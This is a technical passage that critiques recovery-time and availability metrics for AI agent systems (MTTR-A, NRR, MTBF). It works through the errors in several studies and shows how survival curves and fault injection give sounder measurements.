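1 − a ≤ 1 / (1 + a).

The gap between the two sides is a² / (1 + a). It is tiny when recovery is much shorter than running time, and large otherwise:

| Average running time | Average recovery time | NRR | Availability |
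|---|---|---|---|
| 99 s | 1 s | 0.990 | 99.0% |
| 9 s | 1 s | 0.889 | 90.0% |
| 2 s | 1 s | 0.500 | 66.7% |
| 1 s | 1 s | 0 | 50.0% |
| 1 s | 2 s | −1 | 33.3% |

This result is the paper's first theorem, and Or's proof is correct. The bound seems unnecessary, though, because the two numbers needed to calculate NRR are enough to calculate availability exactly.

NRR makes more sense when MTBF is measured from one failure to the next, because availability is then (MTBF − MTTR) / MTBF, which equals NRR. NRR is therefore either availability itself or a pessimistic approximation to it, depending on how the operator defines MTBF.

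### The experiment

Or tried out the metrics using LangGraph, a software library in which developers build an agent workflow as a graph of steps, or nodes. The workflow had three nodes:

1. *Reasoning.* This node takes a query and finds the best match in AG News, a collection of news articles. It represents the query and the article as vectors (lists of numbers that capture meaning) and computes the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
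2. *Drift check.* If the cosine is below 0.6, this node declares a fault. It also declares some faults at random.
3. *Recovery.* This node picks one of four recovery actions by a weighted random choice, with simulated delays for deciding and executing.

The workflow ran 200 times, with these results:

| Recovery action | Recoveries | Median time | Standard deviation | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
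| Retrying the tool | 42 | 4.46 s | 0.61 s | 5.40 s |
| Replanning | 93 | 5.94 s | 0.70 s | 6.81 s |
| Rollback | 44 | 6.99 s | 0.43 s | 7.45 s |
| Human approval | 21 | 12.22 s | 0.68 s | 12.77 s |
| All | 200 | 6.21 s | 2.14 s | 10.73 s |

We can learn very little about real agents from these times, because they consist mostly of delays set in the simulation. Retries were faster than rollbacks because the simulation gave them shorter delays. A simulated decision delay also can't support Or's conclusion that LangGraph adds negligible time to the choice of a recovery action. Twelve seconds is very quick for a human approval. The operator in Li's tests, who was also simulated, took 15 minutes.

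The numbers of recoveries add up to 200, so every run had a fault and every fault led to a recovery. In ReInBench, by contrast, agents never recovered from 678 of their 1,403 errors. The procedure counts a recovery as complete when the chosen action finishes, without rerunning the search to check whether the similarity has risen above 0.6. A recovery therefore shows at most that the system resumed work, not that anything was corrected.

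It is also doubtful that the faults were cases of drift. The workflow searched news articles for 16 queries, including "tool retries and backoff" and "consensus voting disagreement". News articles are the wrong collection for such queries, so poor matches would be expected even if the agent's reasoning were sound.

Finally, Or reports that recovery times stayed steady over the 200 runs and that faults did not cascade. But the runs were independent, so a fault in one could not have caused a fault in the next.

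The experiment shows that software can log the necessary timestamps and compute the proposed metrics from them. In the paper, Or acknowledges that the environment was partly simulated and the delays were controlled, and calls for tests on traces from working systems, such as customer-service and data-analysis agents. Because a system can recover quickly and still give poor answers, Or also recommends reporting task success alongside MTTR-A.

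### How much time went on recovery?

The headline result uses a median recovery time of 6.21 seconds and an MTBF of 6.73 seconds:

NRR = 1 − 6.21 / 6.73 = 0.077.

From this, Or concludes that the system was stable and spent about 8% of its running time on corrective action (roughly 10% in the paper's next paragraph). This misreads NRR, which estimates the share of time the system works. A value of 0.077 is very low and, by the paper's own guide, suggests instability.

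The actual share of time spent on recovery depends on the meaning of MTBF:

| Meaning of MTBF | Running time between faults | Share of time spent on recovery |
|---|---|---|
| From recovery to the next fault | 6.73 s | 6.21 / (6.73 + 6.21) = 48% |
| From one fault to the next | 6.73 − 6.21 = 0.52 s | 6.21 / 6.73 = 92% |

The 48% figure follows from Or's written definition. For recovery to take up only 8% of the time, the system would have to run correctly for about 71 seconds between faults.

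Two details in the paper suggest that 92% is closer to what happened in the simulation. The algorithm estimates MTBF from "inter-fault intervals", which seems to mean the time from one fault to the next. The paper also gives MTBF and recovery time the same standard deviation, 2.14 seconds. One would expect them to match if each interval consisted of a recovery plus a short search of nearly constant length, but the match would be a strange coincidence if MTBF measured only running time.

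Neither percentage is strong evidence about agent systems in general. Every run contained a fault, so the time between faults depended on how fast the simulation completed its loop rather than on how often an agent makes mistakes.

### A median in place of the mean

Or's formula defines MTTR-A as a mean, but the algorithm sets it equal to the median, and the NRR of 0.077 comes from the median. The mean was probably about 6.5 seconds, judging by the median and number of recoveries for each action, and using it would lower NRR to about 0.03.

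A median is a reasonable description of a typical recovery, but it can't go into a formula for availability, which depends on the total time lost. Suppose human approvals in the experiment had taken 15 minutes instead of 12 seconds. They were already the slowest recoveries, so the median would still be 6.21 seconds and NRR would still be 0.077. But the mean recovery time would be about 100 seconds. Taking the MTBF of 6.73 seconds as running time, availability would be

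6.73 / (6.73 + 100) = 6.3%.

This is less than 0.077, so NRR is no longer a lower bound. The theorem assumes a mean, and the algorithm doesn't supply one.

### The variance-aware bound

The paper's second theorem tries to allow for variation in recovery times. It replaces the mean recovery time μ with a longer time, μ + kσ, where σ is the standard deviation and k depends on the desired confidence α:

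NRR_α = 1 − (μ + kσ) / MTBF.

According to Or, availability is at least this high with probability α or more. The proof uses Cantelli's inequality, by which a random quantity with any distribution has at most a 1 / (1 + k²) chance of being k or more standard deviations above its mean.

To be 95% sure that a recovery takes less than μ + kσ, that chance has to be at most 5%. In general, we need 1 / (1 + k²) = 1 − α, which gives

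k = √(α / (1 − α)).

Or uses the fraction upside down, k = √((1 − α) / α). Then 1 / (1 + k²) equals α, and Cantelli's inequality guarantees a probability of only 1 − α. Here is the difference for α = 0.95, using the experiment's median as the mean, as the algorithm does:

| | k in the paper | Correct k |
|---|---|---|
| Value of k | 0.23 | 4.36 |
| Time limit, μ + kσ | 6.70 s | 15.54 s |
| Guaranteed chance that a recovery is within the limit | 5% | 95% |
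| NRR_α | 0.004 | −1.31 |

The paper's time limit gets shorter as the desired confidence rises, from 8.35 seconds at 50% to 6.70 seconds at 95%, which is one sign of the mistake. The experimental results also contradict the 95% figure. Half of the rollbacks took 6.99 seconds or more, a tenth of the replans took 6.81 seconds or more, and human approvals took about 12 seconds, so at least a quarter of all recoveries exceeded the 6.70-second limit.

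Correcting k doesn't fix the theorem, because the proof makes the more basic error of putting the length of a single, random recovery into the formula for long-run availability. Short and long recoveries average out over a long run, so only their mean length matters. A system that always recovers in 6 seconds has the same long-run availability as one that takes 1 second or 11 seconds with equal probability, as long as their average running times are equal.

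The theorem's conclusion is still true. NRR with the true mean is already a lower bound on availability, so it remains one after the subtraction for any k that isn't negative. This holds with certainty, not just with probability α. But the subtraction makes the bound less informative, and with the correct k the lower bound on availability is −131%.

The variance would instead be useful for making a promise about individual recoveries. If the mean and standard deviation were known to be 6.21 and 2.14 seconds, an operator could tell customers that at least 95% of recoveries will take less than 15.54 seconds, whatever the shape of the distribution.

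The fifth version of the paper, from December 26, 2025, still has the incorrect k.

### When does the clock start?

Or's paper describes MTTR-A as the time it takes to detect drift and restore coherence, and includes detection time in the sum of the parts. But its formula measures recovery time from the moment the system detects the fault, when detection is already over. The two are consistent only if "detection time" means the time a detector needs to process its data. For a monitor that checks a 20-minute log in a fraction of a second, that definition would leave out nearly all of the delay before detection.

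The LangGraph experiment doesn't bring out the problem, because the drift check came straight after the search. In a live system the difference can be enormous. Suppose the freight system had worked correctly for 500 hours before that Monday:

| Start of the outage | Time counted as correct | Time counted as recovery | NRR | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset, Monday 09:00 | 500 hours | 73 hours | 0.854 | 87.3% |
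| Detection, Thursday 09:00 | 572 hours | 1 hour | 0.998 | 99.8% |

If the clock starts at detection, the 72 hours of wrong recommendations count as correct service, and NRR is well above the true availability of 87.3%. A company could raise its NRR by removing a monitor, because the faults it then missed would count as uptime.

### Averaging over agents

The formula for the system gives every agent the same weight, however many times it failed. Imagine that one agent has 99 recoveries of 1 second each and another has a single recovery of 101 seconds. Their individual averages are 1 second and 101 seconds, so the system's MTTR-A is

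(1 + 101) / 2 = 51 seconds.

The mean of all 100 recoveries is only (99 + 101) / 100 = 2 seconds, and the median is 1 second. An average over agents might help find an agent that recovers badly, but it doesn't measure how long the average recovery in this system takes. It is also undefined if an agent has never failed, because calculating that agent's score requires dividing by zero.

There is a second difficulty with using agents' averages to describe a system. Suppose each of the three agents in the freight system works correctly for 60 minutes on average and then takes 6 minutes to recover, independently of the others. Each agent has an NRR of 1 − 6/60 = 0.9, and so does the system, according to the formulas. If the service is correct only when all three agents are working, its availability is

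(60 / 66)³ = 75%.

Again, NRR is not a lower bound. The theorem applies to something that alternates between working and recovering, as the whole system does, but the system runs for shorter periods than its individual agents. With three agents, a fault interrupts the service about every 20 minutes, not every 60. If agents could cover for each other, the error would be in the other direction, and the system's availability could be much higher than the average agent's.

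The solution is to define correct service for the whole system and time its outages directly. The per-agent figures can then help explain where the outages come from.

### A follow-up with real detection delays

*Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) used MTTR-A again, with clearer definitions and a harder test. The method is named after the Kalman filter, which estimates the state of a changing system. The filter predicts each new measurement and checks how far off the prediction was.

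In the new experiment, an agent spends 30 steps looking for passages to answer a question from a dataset called HotpotQA. At each step, software compares the passage it found with what the agent's current state would lead it to expect. The size of the surprise is

ν = 1 − cos(expected, found),

and the drift score is the average of ν² / S over the last three steps, where S is a scaling constant taken from normal runs. If the score exceeds a threshold, set at the 95th percentile for normal runs, the system tries to recover. It counts as recovered when the score falls to 85% of the threshold or less. Unlike the LangGraph experiment, this one has a definite test for recovery.

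Starting at step 5 in each of 120 runs, Or gave the search tool a query from a different question, so it returned genuine passages about the wrong subject. The system detected drift in 79.2% of the runs, after an average of 7.81 steps. It recovered in only 3% of those runs (about three).

MTTR-A was 4.00 steps. Or defines it as the average over successful recoveries, so it describes about three of the 120 runs. The paper now states that the measurement starts at detection. If the faults in those three runs took as long to detect as the others, recovery took about 12 steps from onset.

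Or is open about the low recovery rate, and emphasizes that detecting a problem and recovering from it are separate abilities. The results with parts of the system removed show why MTTR-A needs a recovery rate next to it:

| Version | Runs with drift detected | Recovered, of those detected | MTTR-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 79% | 3% | 4.00 steps |
| Without rollback | 100% | 11% | 9.62 steps |
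| Without control over how strongly new passages change the agent's state | 100% | 19% | 4.00 steps |
| Without a fallback for the search tool | 78% | 0% | None |
| No recovery mechanisms | 7% | 0% | None |

The full system and the version without control over new passages have the same MTTR-A, although one's recovery rate is six times the other's. The version without rollback has the worst MTTR-A, but it recovered more often than the full system did. In the discussion, Or writes that rollback makes recovery more frequent, but these results show the opposite. No version recovered without a fallback for the search tool.

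The higher recovery rates may not reflect real recovery, because the drift score can fall either when the search finds relevant passages again or when the agent adapts to irrelevant ones. The agent with no recovery mechanisms adapted to irrelevant passages, and its drift score fell while its state moved further and further from the original question. Similarly, a freight researcher that kept receiving prices for Bergen instead of Oslo might adapt to them, and the alarm would stop.

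Aware of this danger, Or separately measures how far the agent's state has moved from the question, but doesn't use that measure to decide whether the agent has recovered. In some of the extra recoveries in the table, the agent could therefore have adapted to the wrong subject. For the version with the 19% recovery rate, Or suggests as much by attributing the extra recoveries to "aggressive adaptation".

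*How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), which tests agents that operate graphical interfaces, times recovery and handles failed recoveries differently. It starts the clock at the first step off the correct path. It reports the share of successful recoveries and the average recovery time, and combines the two in a single score. Each recovery counts as 1 divided by the number of steps it took, each failure to recover counts as 0, and the score is the average of these values.

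If every recovery took four steps, the full system in Or's experiment would score 0.03 / 4, or about 0.008, and the version with a 19% recovery rate would score about 0.048. Unlike MTTR-A, this score distinguishes between them. But it changes little when a long recovery gets longer. Going from 20 steps to 40 lowers a recovery's contribution by only 0.025, even though it adds 20 steps of incorrect operation.

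*Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) measures recovery time from a tool's failure until correct execution resumes. Agents that ask a language model what to do after each failure take 1 to 2.5 seconds to recover, and workflows with a prewritten fallback take about 10 milliseconds. When several tools fail in a combination the programmers didn't anticipate, such a workflow may continue without reporting an error, and Bholani calls its recovery time "effectively infinite". MTTR-A would leave that failure out of the average, so the workflow's score would still be about 10 milliseconds.

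## How to estimate recovery time from observed runs

MTTR-A leaves unrecovered failures out of its average and can start measuring recovery time after most of the damage has happened. An investigator can avoid both problems by settling a few questions before looking at the results.

### A measurement procedure

1. *Write down the recovery criterion.* For the freight system, it might be "the recommendation uses prices that the carriers would honor today". The criterion should also say how long the system has to keep meeting it. One right answer between two wrong ones is probably luck, so the investigator might require five right answers in a row and date the recovery to the first of them.
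2. *Mark the onset afterwards, from the trace.* At 09:00 on Monday, nobody could have known that €61 was the wrong price. Two people should mark the onset separately and report how far apart their marks are. If the investigator injected the fault, the onset is the moment when it first produces a wrong state, which can be later than the injection. A stale page planted at 08:00 does nothing until the researcher agent fetches it.
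3. *Mark detection and recovery separately.* Detection needs a rule too. GitLab's *Incident Metrics*, a page in the software company's handbook, counts an incident as internally detected only if an alert fired no later than the moment the incident was created. An alert that staff attach afterwards doesn't count. Agents sometimes recover without showing that they noticed anything, and then the detection time should stay blank.
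4. *Choose a clock* in advance, and log the others as well.
5. *Keep the episodes that did not end in recovery*, and note how long each one was under observation.
6. *Report each type of fault separately.*

Companies that skip the early steps record durations that mean very little. *Rethinking Reliability* (Nash, 2022) describes a public database of almost 10,000 software incident reports and calls their durations "grey data" because companies differ on who decides when an incident started and ended. One 116-hour entry made the video company Wistia appear to have had a terrible quarter, but the entry was for an update to some logs that had caused little concern.

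The choice of clock matters because each one hides something:

| Clock | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | The delay that users experience | Whether the agent or its surroundings caused the delay. A faster server shortens recovery even if the agent behaves exactly as before |
| Steps | How much the agent had to do, on any hardware | How long a step takes. A mouse click and an hour's wait for approval can both count as one |
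| Tokens | Much of the cost of recovering | Waiting, which uses no tokens. Models also divide text differently, so their counts aren't directly comparable |
| Tasks | How many jobs the error could have affected | The time between jobs. A system with one job a week can recover "within one task" and be wrong for a week |

In multi-agent systems, recovery time measured in steps depends on how parallel steps are counted. If three agents work in parallel and take ten steps each, the recovery took ten steps if simultaneous steps count as one, or 30 if all the agents' steps are added together. The counting method needs to be reported with the result.

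Recovery time needs a separate figure for each type of fault because a pooled average depends on the mix of faults. Suppose system A recovers from timeouts in 2 steps and from stale data in 20, while system B takes 3 and 30. If stale data accounts for half of A's faults but only a tenth of B's, and timeouts account for the rest, A averages 11 steps and B averages 5.7, even though A recovers faster from both types of fault.

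### Errors that outlast the observation

Imagine an investigator who watches ten errors for 20 steps each. The agents recover from seven of them, after 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 5 steps. The other three are still unresolved when observation stops. There are several ways to summarize this:

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of the seven recoveries | 16 / 7 = 2.3 steps |
| Mean of all ten, with unresolved errors counted as 20 steps | 76 / 10 = 7.6 steps |
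| Median of all ten | 2.5 steps |
| Share unresolved after 20 steps | 30% |

The mean of 2.3 steps includes only the errors that the agents corrected, so it can improve when the agents get worse. If they had never recovered from the error that took 5 steps, the mean would have fallen to 11 / 6, or 1.8.

The capped mean of 7.6 includes every error, but it depends on when the investigator stopped the runs. With a limit of 50 steps and no further recoveries, the capped mean would be 16.6. The true mean is at least 7.6, because the unresolved errors would have lasted 20 steps or more.

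The median is 2.5 steps under either limit. It would still be 2.5 if the last three errors had taken only 6 steps each, so it doesn't show how long those errors lasted. If more than half the errors were unresolved, the data wouldn't determine a median. People usually report the 30% as the share that "never" recovers, but that is a guess about what would have happened after step 20.

A fuller report is the *survival curve*, a tool from medical statistics. It gives the share of errors still unresolved at each point after onset:

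| Steps since onset | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still unresolved | 100% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

The curve contains the other summaries that cover all ten errors. It reaches 50% at step 2 and leaves it at step 3, which gives the median of 2.5. It ends in a plateau at 30%. The area under it up to step 20 is

1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 + (15 × 0.3) = 7.6,

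the capped mean. It would also show long tails like the one in ReInBench, where the median was two or three steps and the longest recovery took 78.

Real runs rarely all last equally long. Suppose the three unresolved errors were under observation for only 2, 4 and 20 steps, because two of the runs ended early. Counting all three as unrecovered gives 30%, which is unfair to agents that ran out of time. Dropping the two short ones gives 1 in 8, or 12.5%, which is too generous. The standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, uses each error for as long as it was under observation. At each step where a recovery happens, it multiplies the curve by the share of errors still being watched that did *not* recover at that step:

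- Step 1: two of ten recover, so the curve falls to 8/10 = 80%.
- Step 2: three of eight recover, so it falls to 80% × 5/8 = 50%.
- Step 3: one of the four still under observation recovers, leaving 50% × 3/4 = 37.5%.
- Step 5: one of the remaining two recovers, leaving 37.5% × 1/2 = 18.75%.

This assumes that the errors cut off early were no harder to recover from than the rest, which is reasonable if a run ended because the test budget ran out. If the run ended because the agent delivered its answer with the error still in it, the assumption is wrong and the error should count as unrecovered.

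### Why users see longer outages than operators do

Long recoveries are rare, but users are disproportionately likely to run into them. Brooker (2026), in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, explains that an operator counts each outage once, while the number of users who hit an outage grows with its length. If X is the length of an outage, a user who arrives at a random moment during one waits on average

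E[X²] / (2E[X]) = ½ (E[X] + Var(X) / E[X]),

where E means the average and Var the variance. If all outages are equally long, the variance is zero and the wait is half an outage. The more the lengths vary, the longer the wait.

In Brooker's example, half of all outages last 30 minutes or less, and one in a hundred lasts ten hours or more. If outage lengths follow a log-normal distribution, a common model for skewed data, the MTTR is 69 minutes. Customers experience a much longer mean, which Brooker puts at about six hours. That figure is the average total length of the outage a customer encounters. The formula counts only the remaining wait and gives three hours.

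Brooker therefore objects to trimmed means, which discard the longest outages before averaging. A retry can sometimes hide a slow response from the user, but nothing similar can hide a slow recovery.

### Davidovič's test of MTTR

Even an operator who only wants to know whether recovery is getting faster may be unable to tell from MTTR. Davidovič (2021), an engineer at Google, tested this in *Incident Metrics in SRE* using Monte Carlo simulation, which means repeating a calculation many times with random draws. (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running.)

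According to Nash, the data came from Google's own incidents and other companies' public status pages. Charts from the study, reproduced by Nash (2022), in *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*, cover three unnamed companies with 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents. The durations were heavily skewed, with many short incidents and a few very long ones. The simulation worked like this:

1. Take a few hundred real incidents and split them into two halves.
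2. Shorten the incidents in one half, as if the company had bought a product that really worked.
3. Compare the MTTRs of the two halves.
4. Repeat many times with new random splits.

About a third of the time, the half with the shortened incidents had the longer MTTR, so a real improvement looked like a deterioration. In other repetitions, the improvement looked much larger than it was. Nash repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies and found the same.

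Davidovič also ran the simulation without shortening anything. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024), a post on a blog about software incidents, quotes Davidovič as reporting that many of the simulated comparisons still showed MTTR getting much shorter or much longer. If the halves are the same size, the second should look better about half the time by luck alone, so it is more useful to measure how often it looks *much* better.

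Brooker's distribution gives a rough idea of how the two kinds of mistake depend on the number of incidents:

| Incidents in each half | MTTR rises although every incident got 10% shorter | MTTR appears at least 10% better although nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About a third of the time | About a third of the time |
| 1,000 | 12% | 13% |
| 10,000 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

Few companies have 1,000 comparable incidents, let alone 10,000. Davidovič concludes that MTTR is poorly suited to decisions and trend analysis, and proposes other measurements for particular contexts. Nash adds that using a median doesn't solve the problem, although outliers affect a median less than a mean.

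Verica, the software company where Nash worked at the time, suggested several replacements, which the trade magazine CSO summarized. One is the service-level objective, a commitment about the service users receive, such as "99% of recommendations use a price less than a day old". Another is the cost of coordination, which is how many people, teams and tools it took to deal with an incident. Verica also recommended studying near misses and tracking how many people read the incident reports.

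Some of these measures are easier to collect for agents than for people. A trace already records how many agents, messages and tokens a recovery took. It also records near misses, such as a wrong price that the checker corrected before the dispatcher saw it.

The argument over MTTR continues. On a Google (2026) podcast recorded at a conference for reliability engineers that year, one guest complained that MTTR had returned in a keynote, and another said it had come back even though Davidovič had "killed it".

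### What injecting thousands of faults would change

"The only way to have more data for MTTR is to have more incidents," says Nash in *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, and companies don't want more incidents. In a test environment, agent developers can get more data by injecting a fault, recording the recovery, resetting everything and repeating the process 10,000 times.

This weakens the objection about small samples, though the sources disagree on how much. CSO reports that Verica found cutting durations by 10% did not reliably lower MTTR at any sample size. But Nash says one company with thousands of incidents came close to showing the true improvement, though its results were still sometimes wrong. The table above suggests that larger samples help if the tail of long recoveries isn't too heavy.

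With a very heavy tail, even 10,000 recoveries may be too few to estimate the mean recovery time. A Surfing Complexity post simulated incidents from a power-law distribution, in which extremely long incidents are rare but account for much of the total time. The true mean was 15 minutes, and each month had 25 incidents. The monthly MTTR started below 5 minutes, rose to about 12 in month three, gradually fell, and then rose sharply in month twelve. A manager would have seen progress and setbacks, even though the underlying distribution stayed the same. The post cites a result by Nassim Nicholas Taleb that estimating the mean of one such distribution takes over a billion times as many observations as for a bell curve.

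A time limit makes the mean easier to estimate by limiting how much recovery times can vary. If every episode stops at 20 steps, the standard deviation can't exceed 10, so 10,000 independent episodes give the capped mean to within about 0.2 steps. The capped data don't show what happens after step 20, so a report has to give the share of episodes still unresolved next to the mean.

Injecting faults also lets an experimenter hold the difficulty of an incident constant, which larger samples of live incidents can't do. Surfing Complexity's *TTR* (2024) quotes John Allspaw, a well-known writer on incidents, as saying that you can't tell from a long recovery time whether a complex incident was handled well or a simple one was handled poorly. If two agent systems are given the same fault at the same point in the same job, and one takes twice as long to recover on average, the difficulty of the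 fault doesn't explain the difference.

Another objection to recovery time is that it doesn't measure harm. Nash found essentially no correlation between duration and severity in about 7,000 incidents, with only tiny effects at two companies. An agent can send a payment to the wrong company and notice ten seconds later, but the mistake can still be expensive.

*Incident Management Metrics That Matter* (de Vesine and Luck, 2025) warns that MTTR also creates "perverse incentives". For example, the freight system's single 73-hour outage gives an MTTR of 73 hours. Ten additional one-minute outages would lower the MTTR to 6.7 hours, even though the system would be down for longer in total.

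The most serious remaining difficulty is that the experimenter chooses the faults. Ten thousand repetitions of a timeout say a great deal about timeouts and nothing about stale prices. Suppose the goal is to estimate the average recovery time over all the faults a system might meet. With n runs in total, m runs of each fault, and a correlation of ρ between the recovery times of two runs with the same fault, the runs are worth only

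n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, then 1,000 runs made up of ten faults repeated 100 times are worth about 20. Repeating each fault 1,000 times, for 10,000 runs, is still worth about 20. Adding new kinds of fault would help far more than adding repetitions. Even then, the faults have to resemble those in real service, and their shares in the average have to match how often each occurs there.

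### Failures with a common cause

Repeated errors cause a similar problem for MTBF. Between Monday and Thursday, every recommendation based on Carrier A's old price was wrong for the same reason. If there were 30, the investigator could count 30 failures or one.

People often use MTBF to predict how likely a system is to get through a job without failing. If failures come independently and at a constant rate, the chance of no failure in a period of length t is e^(−t / MTBF). A system with 40 brief failures in 1,000 hours has an MTBF of about 25 hours, so its chance of getting through an eight-hour shift would be e^(−8/25), or 73%.

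Now suppose that two bad tool updates caused 20 failures each, in separate shifts. The average is the same, but 123 of the 125 shifts (98%) had no failures, so the prediction was much too pessimistic overall. During the two bad shifts it was too optimistic, because one failure meant that more were coming.

The estimate is also less certain when failures share a cause. Agents that share a language model, a memory or a search tool are especially likely to fail together. If 40 failures are independent, the failure rate has a relative standard error of about 1/√40, or 16%, but if they come from only two independent causes, the error is closer to 1/√2, or 71%. According to CSO, Verica gave the uneven arrival of failures as one reason why MTTR doesn't suit software, and the same unevenness makes predictions from MTBF less reliable.

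The formula for availability still applies, because it uses only average uptime and average downtime. A sensible rule is to count all failures from one cause as a single outage that lasts until somebody removes the cause, and to report the number of failed jobs separately. Under this rule, the freight system had one 73-hour outage with 30 wrong recommendations.

Failures per task are a better measure than failures per hour when the work itself causes the errors. An agent that misreads one price list in 100 fails about once every ten days if it reads ten lists a day, and about ten times a day if it reads 1,000. Its failures per hour rise a hundredfold, although the agent is just as reliable.

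Failures per hour is a better measure when the cause is present whether or not anyone is using the system, such as an expired password or an outage of a carrier's website. If tasks vary greatly in length, failures per step may be fairer than failures per task or per hour, since a six-hour research job has many more chances to go wrong than a two-minute quote.

### Recovery times from a tool router and a chemical plant

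Two studies report recovery in seconds, but they obtained those seconds in very different ways.

Bholani's software router stores a map of an agent's tools, with a weight for each connection. When a tool fails, the router sets the weight of using it to infinity and finds the remaining route to the goal with the lowest total weight. For example, if the usual payment service is down, a refund goes through another one. The router calls a language model only if no route is left. Bholani compared it with an agent that calls a model for every decision and with a workflow that has prewritten fallbacks. The comparison used 19 single-agent scenarios in customer support, travel booking and content moderation.

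Bholani simulated the tools and used a script in place of the language model. The recovery time of 1 to 2.5 seconds for the agent that consults a model was therefore calculated from three to five calls at an assumed 300 to 500 milliseconds each. Bholani's estimate that such an agent would spend 17 minutes a day on recovery also assumes 10,000 tasks a day, a tool failure in 5% of them, and two seconds per recovery.

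The router reportedly recovers in under a millisecond however many tools fail, but that figure covers only the time to find a new route. When email and text messages were both down, no route was left and the router needed two calls to a model, which would take 0.6 to 1 second on the same assumptions. The figure also leaves out the time it takes to notice the failure. If a tool has to time out after ten seconds, users wait at least ten seconds with any of the three designs, and the router's advantage of a second or two matters much less.

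Bholani reports unrecovered failures more frankly than most, giving their recovery times as "effectively infinite." These failures occurred in three of the 13 scenarios with broken tools, when the workflow with prewritten fallbacks dropped a step. In one, a customer got a refund but no message about it. A single infinite value makes the mean infinite, while the median stays at about 10 milliseconds. On a survival curve, these cases would appear as a plateau at 3/13, or 23%. That figure doesn't predict the rate in real service, because Bholani chose the scenarios and estimates that only 2% to 5% of tool failures in service would involve such combinations.

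In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) used real language models to control a simulated plant. In one experiment, the plant had four connected tanks, a main pump, a bypass pump and several valves. After a fault, one agent chose a state for the plant to move to, and another chose which pumps and valves to switch on. Ordinary software simulated the proposal and checked it against the safety rules. If the proposal failed, the agents got an explanation and tried again, up to a limit. A run succeeded if the plant reached a stable state within the limit and without a safety violation.

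Each model faced each fault ten times. Both models are now old:

| Fault | GPT-4.1-mini: successes | Mean time | GPT-4o-mini: successes | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed pump | 10 | 35.5 s | 10 | 38.6 s |
| Degraded pump | 10 | 34.0 s | 5 | 33.2 s |
| Clogging | 10 | 33.7 s | 10 | 50.5 s |
| Faulty sensor | 10 | 30.7 s | 6 | 42.4 s |
| Leak | 10 | 32.2 s | 10 | 45.0 s |

GPT-4o-mini had its fastest average time, 33.2 seconds, on the degraded pump, the fault it handled worst. It was slightly faster than GPT-4.1-mini on that fault but failed in half of the runs. Vyas and colleagues don't say whether the mean includes the failed runs. Including them may have lowered the mean because the agents gave up, while excluding them may have left out the harder runs. A survival curve for each model would have settled the question.

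The breakdown by fault also shows where to look for a remedy. With the degraded pump, the agent choosing the equipment kept switching on the main pump when it shouldn't have, and 71 of its 184 activations were wrong. With the faulty sensor, that agent made no mistakes, but the planning agent sent the liquid through the bypass when the normal route still worked. An overall success rate would hide these differences. The rate reported for GPT-4o-mini, 51 out of 60, also slightly overstates how well the system handled faults, because it apparently includes ten fault-free trials. Across the five faults, the system succeeded in only 41 of 50 runs.

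Ten runs per fault is a small sample. Five successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 81%, and even ten out of ten are compatible with a rate as low as 69%.

Vyas and colleagues measure recovery time from "fault onset (or detection)" to stabilization. In their tests, onset and detection may have been close together, since they assumed that the monitoring software would identify the fault for the agents. In a real plant, a slow leak could go unnoticed for hours, and a 32-second recovery time measured from detection would leave out that delay.

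## How well agent systems tolerate injected faults

Fault tolerance keeps the service correct while a fault is present, whereas recovery restores correct service after a failure. The engineer's fix to the freight company's search tool on Thursday was recovery, because the service had already been wrong for three days.

In the availability formula, tolerating more faults lengthens MTBF, while recovering faster shortens MTTR. Better fault tolerance can also raise MTTR if it removes short outages from the average. Suppose nine faults each cause a one-minute outage and a tenth fault causes a 60-minute outage, for an MTTR of 6.9 minutes. If the system then tolerates the first nine faults, only the tenth outage remains and MTTR rises to 60 minutes.

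### The usual measure and what it omits

Researchers usually measure fault tolerance by dividing a system's score with faults by its score without them. Rabanser and colleagues cap the result at 1:

fault robustness = min(accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, 1).

A system that completes 80 of 100 tasks normally and 72 with injected faults scores 0.90, the ratio of the two counts. A matched version of the score is the fraction of tasks completed without faults that the system still completes when faults are injected. If 12 of the 72 successes are tasks that failed in the fault-free run, the system completed only 60 of the original 80 again, and its matched score is 0.75.

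The matched score reveals damage that new successes would hide, but it also counts ordinary inconsistency as damage. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every attempt would repeat only 90% of its successes in a second run, even without a fault. A matched score therefore needs a second fault-free run for comparison.

Neither version shows the agent's score without faults. An agent that scores 40% with or without faults gets a perfect 1, while one that falls from 95% to 85% gets 0.89, even though it is right more than twice as often. The cap also hides cases where faults improve the results.

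Neither version accounts for recovery time, so a run that recovers from a timeout in a second scores the same as one that takes an hour, provided both end correctly. If the score covers only the final answer, a run that pays an invoice twice also scores the same as one that pays it once.

### What happens when messages between agents go wrong

Zhou and colleagues tested this with more than 29,000 runs. Their 100 tasks covered online shopping, shop administration, a Reddit-style forum, programming and office work. They used three language models and three team designs:

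- *Sequential:* a planner instructs a worker, the worker passes its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision.
- *Flat:* the same chain, plus a direct link that carries the worker's evidence to the final agent.
- *Hierarchical:* a supervisor gives the task to a worker, receives the evidence, checks it and decides.

Software between the agents altered messages at one of three points: the request for work, the observation a tool returns, or the handoff of evidence. The researchers did not alter the opening instruction, because losing it could stop the team from starting.

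The main experiment injected lost requests and five handoff faults, in which the evidence was lost, late, incomplete, corrupted or outdated. Of 16,200 planned runs with faults, 15,882 reached the point where the fault was due. The flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of these runs, the sequential teams in 3.3% and the hierarchical teams in 3.2%.

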